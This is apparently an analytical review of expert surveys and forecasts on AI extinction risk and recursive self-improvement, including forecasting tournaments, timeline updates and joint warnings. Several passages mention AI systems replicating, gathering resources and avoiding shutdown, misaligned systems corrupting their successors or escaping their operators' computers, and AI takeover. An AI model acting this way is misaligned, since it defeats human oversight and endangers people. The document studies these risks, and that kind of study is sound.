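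Later surveys mostly asked about things other than the likelihood of extinction. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (June 2026) reported that 272 experts considered AI a severe threat to national security, finance and the information technology sector. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Researchers could favour this for many reasons, including concern about jobs and cyberattacks, so the result does not measure how likely they think extinction is.

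### Specialists against trained forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It brought together specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests), who exchanged arguments in teams for months and could revise their answers. At the end, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Individual answers ranged from under one in a million to well over a third.

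It is unclear which group's forecasts are more reliable. The specialists knew more about AI, but some had entered the field because they were worried about AI. The superforecasters had built their track records on questions that resolve within a year or two, where past frequencies are a good guide. Both groups stopped forecasting in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

The institute then tried to find out why months of argument had brought the two sides no closer. In spring 2023 it recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned. After weeks of discussion, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Misunderstanding explained little of the gap, since each side could describe the other's arguments. The two groups also didn't differ much about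 what would happen in the next few years. The most useful short-term question they found was whether evaluators would see AI systems replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown before 2030, and even knowing the answer would have closed only a small part of the gap.

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly the world changes and how well people respond.

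### Forecasts of fast self-improvement

Surveys about how fast AI might advance predate the systems they are now used to discuss. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom questioned several groups of AI experts for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance that it would within thirty. In AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, researchers assessed the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Half thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds, and 29% thought it likely.

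METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a more precise question of eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and of ten superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms. A developer who uses twice the computing power, with algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has increased effective compute fourfold.

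The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When both groups assumed that AI systems could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%. The sample is tiny, and some participants seem to have understood the question differently, but on this question, at least, the two groups agreed on what evidence would matter. That evidence may come soon. A month is about 160 working hours, which is between two and three doublings from METR's latest time horizon of 27 hours, or about nine months away at the current rate. However, that horizon is for tasks with checkable answers, not open-ended projects.

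Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. He can see internal evidence that outsiders can't, though his company benefits if investors believe him. His forecast is about autonomous recursive self-improvement, but it does not imply that progress would accelerate, because it would come true even if each successor were only slightly better than the last.

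In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

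METR's assessment of Anthropic influenced them most. If AI caused 80% of the doubling in pace, as METR guessed, its contribution on a logarithmic scale is

$$2^{0.8}\approx 1.7.$$

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

A measurement that surprising is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, its contribution is below 2^0.5, or about 1.4. The group also tried simpler methods. Continuing the recent pace with no further acceleration gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and extrapolating employees' reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These results agree fairly well, but much of the data comes from one company, Anthropic.

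### How earlier forecasts turned out

The same group has moved its dates both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presented its scenario of an intelligence explosion, 2027 was the group's most likely year but not its median. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 during the writing, according to *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten). In December 2025, *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, because coding agents were improving faster than the group had expected. The August edition, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), which came before the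 November leap, hardly changed the dates.

These shifts look less erratic given how uncertain the forecasters said they were. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for artificial superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. That is a respectable result for such an unusual scenario, but it covers only the early, less dramatic part.

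Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though the set had only 15 problems, of which it solved five. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks.

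AI Impacts' respondents also gave inconsistent dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that their median year for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. When asked instead about machines able to do every occupation, they gave 2116. Both questions were about feasibility, so a gap of 69 years makes little sense. Epoch AI describes a younger, self-selected group of 421 forecasters, half of whom expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

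This record is a reason to take early dates for automated AI research seriously, since most experts have underestimated the pace of AI progress. It provides almost no evidence about whether the same people can forecast a catastrophe.

### The chance of catastrophe if progress is fast

Most surveys ask for one overall probability of disaster, which hides whether people disagree about speed or about what follows. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute separated the two for its regular panel of experts. It asked for the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, first if AI remained a capable assistant in 2030, and then if it matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers:

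| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the panel's estimates were 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). If *w* is the chance of rapid progress, and there is nothing between slow and rapid, then for 2050

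$$5w+1(1-w)=2,\qquad w=0.25.$$

The figures for 2030 yield almost the same result, 0.24. This is only a rough estimate, because medians from many people need not combine this way and progress could fall between the two cases. Still, it shows that the dispute about speed can explain little of the disagreement about the danger. If rapid progress became certain, the panel's figure for 2050 would rise from 2% to 5%. Someone who puts the danger at 25% must also disagree sharply with the panel about what AI will do once it is that capable, or about how people will respond.

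The METR pilot found the same pattern. For several extreme events, including disasters on the scale of COVID and a halving of world energy use within a year, the experts' median estimates were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed that progress became three or even ten times faster, but the gap remained. The experts generally thought such an acceleration would mean human-level AI, which would then change society drastically. The superforecasters expected physical and technical barriers, and human intervention, to prevent most of that change.

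Neither survey measures loss of control directly. Under the panel's question, an engineered plague released by terrorists would count as an AI catastrophe if AI had directly caused it, but permanent human disempowerment without mass deaths would not.

Even survey specialists have misreported forecasts. In an early report on the same panel, the Forecasting Research Institute presented a forecast of how many panellists would later say a scenario had happened as if it were the probability of the scenario itself. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel would call progress rapid would answer 25%, even if they thought there was no chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the report after readers complained. It also cites Amodei's well-known 25% as a chance of human extinction, but in 2025 he was describing the chance of things going "really, really badly".

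Other individual warnings are just as hard to compare. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. In November Christiano said that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*. If they have not taken over by the end of 2027, that will be only weak evidence against his view, because he called a takeover a risk, not the most likely outcome.

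### Joint warnings

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw a real risk that AI abilities would advance faster than people's capacity to understand or control them, and asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. The signatories included Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. By November, the Future of Life Institute had published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Signatures show that many informed people accept a text, but not how likely each of them thinks a loss of control is.

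*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published on September 28, sets out more of the reasoning. The 22 people who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Pachocki, Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Another, Dawn Song of Berkeley, is also Meta's vice president of AI research, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). All wrote in a personal capacity. They warn that automated research could compress years of progress into months or less, and note that tentative extrapolations show AI completing research projects several months long by mid-2028.

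One of their calculations explains why the effect could be so large. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model uses around 500,000 on a task that takes a researcher a working day, so the daily output is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. With a tenfold margin of error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, whereas the companies employ thousands. The calculation assumes AI that works at expert level and costs no more to run than today's. So many AI researchers would also duplicate one another's work and have to wait for chips.

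The paper acknowledges that kind of friction. It cites estimates of the return to research effort in three areas of AI, and a return above 1 means acceleration. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. Following Cunningham and colleagues, the paper says the gains from AI are below the threshold but probably approaching it.

The paper devotes much less of its argument to extinction. As people do less of the research, they could lose the skill and the opportunity to notice faults. Misaligned systems might then corrupt their successors, or spread outside their operators' computers in networks that are hard to contain. The paper names the marginalisation or extinction of humanity as the extreme result, but it gives no probability and does not work out how extinction would happen. It also lists reasons the danger could be smaller. AI might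 far surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it does so generally, and the need for experiments, materials and permits would still delay new technologies.

### Experts who reject the worry

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal technology". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes this possibility as one in which AI's effects are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to adopt AI cautiously, so they doubt that fast progress in a laboratory would bring equally fast change outside it. The superforecasters said something similar, and this view could be right even if the AI Futures Project's dates are also correct.

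Yann LeCun objects on different grounds. In 2024 he wrote that researchers should have at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control AI much smarter than people. He thinks that models trained mainly on text lack a working understanding of the physical world and cannot plan well, so superhuman AI will need new designs, and engineers can build in safeguards as they develop them. AI now solves famous problems in mathematics without such an understanding of the world, which weakens the first part of his argument as it applies to research. That part still bears on premise 4, because a system would have to handle physical objects to replace human workers. The second part assumes that engineers will have time to correct mistakes, and a fast round of self-improvement would take that time away.

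Thorstad doubts the acceleration because ideas get harder to find, and Klainerman doubts it because nobody has shown an AI system running the whole research process. A sustained acceleration at Anthropic with computing power and staff held fixed would be strong evidence against both views. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept such an acceleration and still expect people to keep control.
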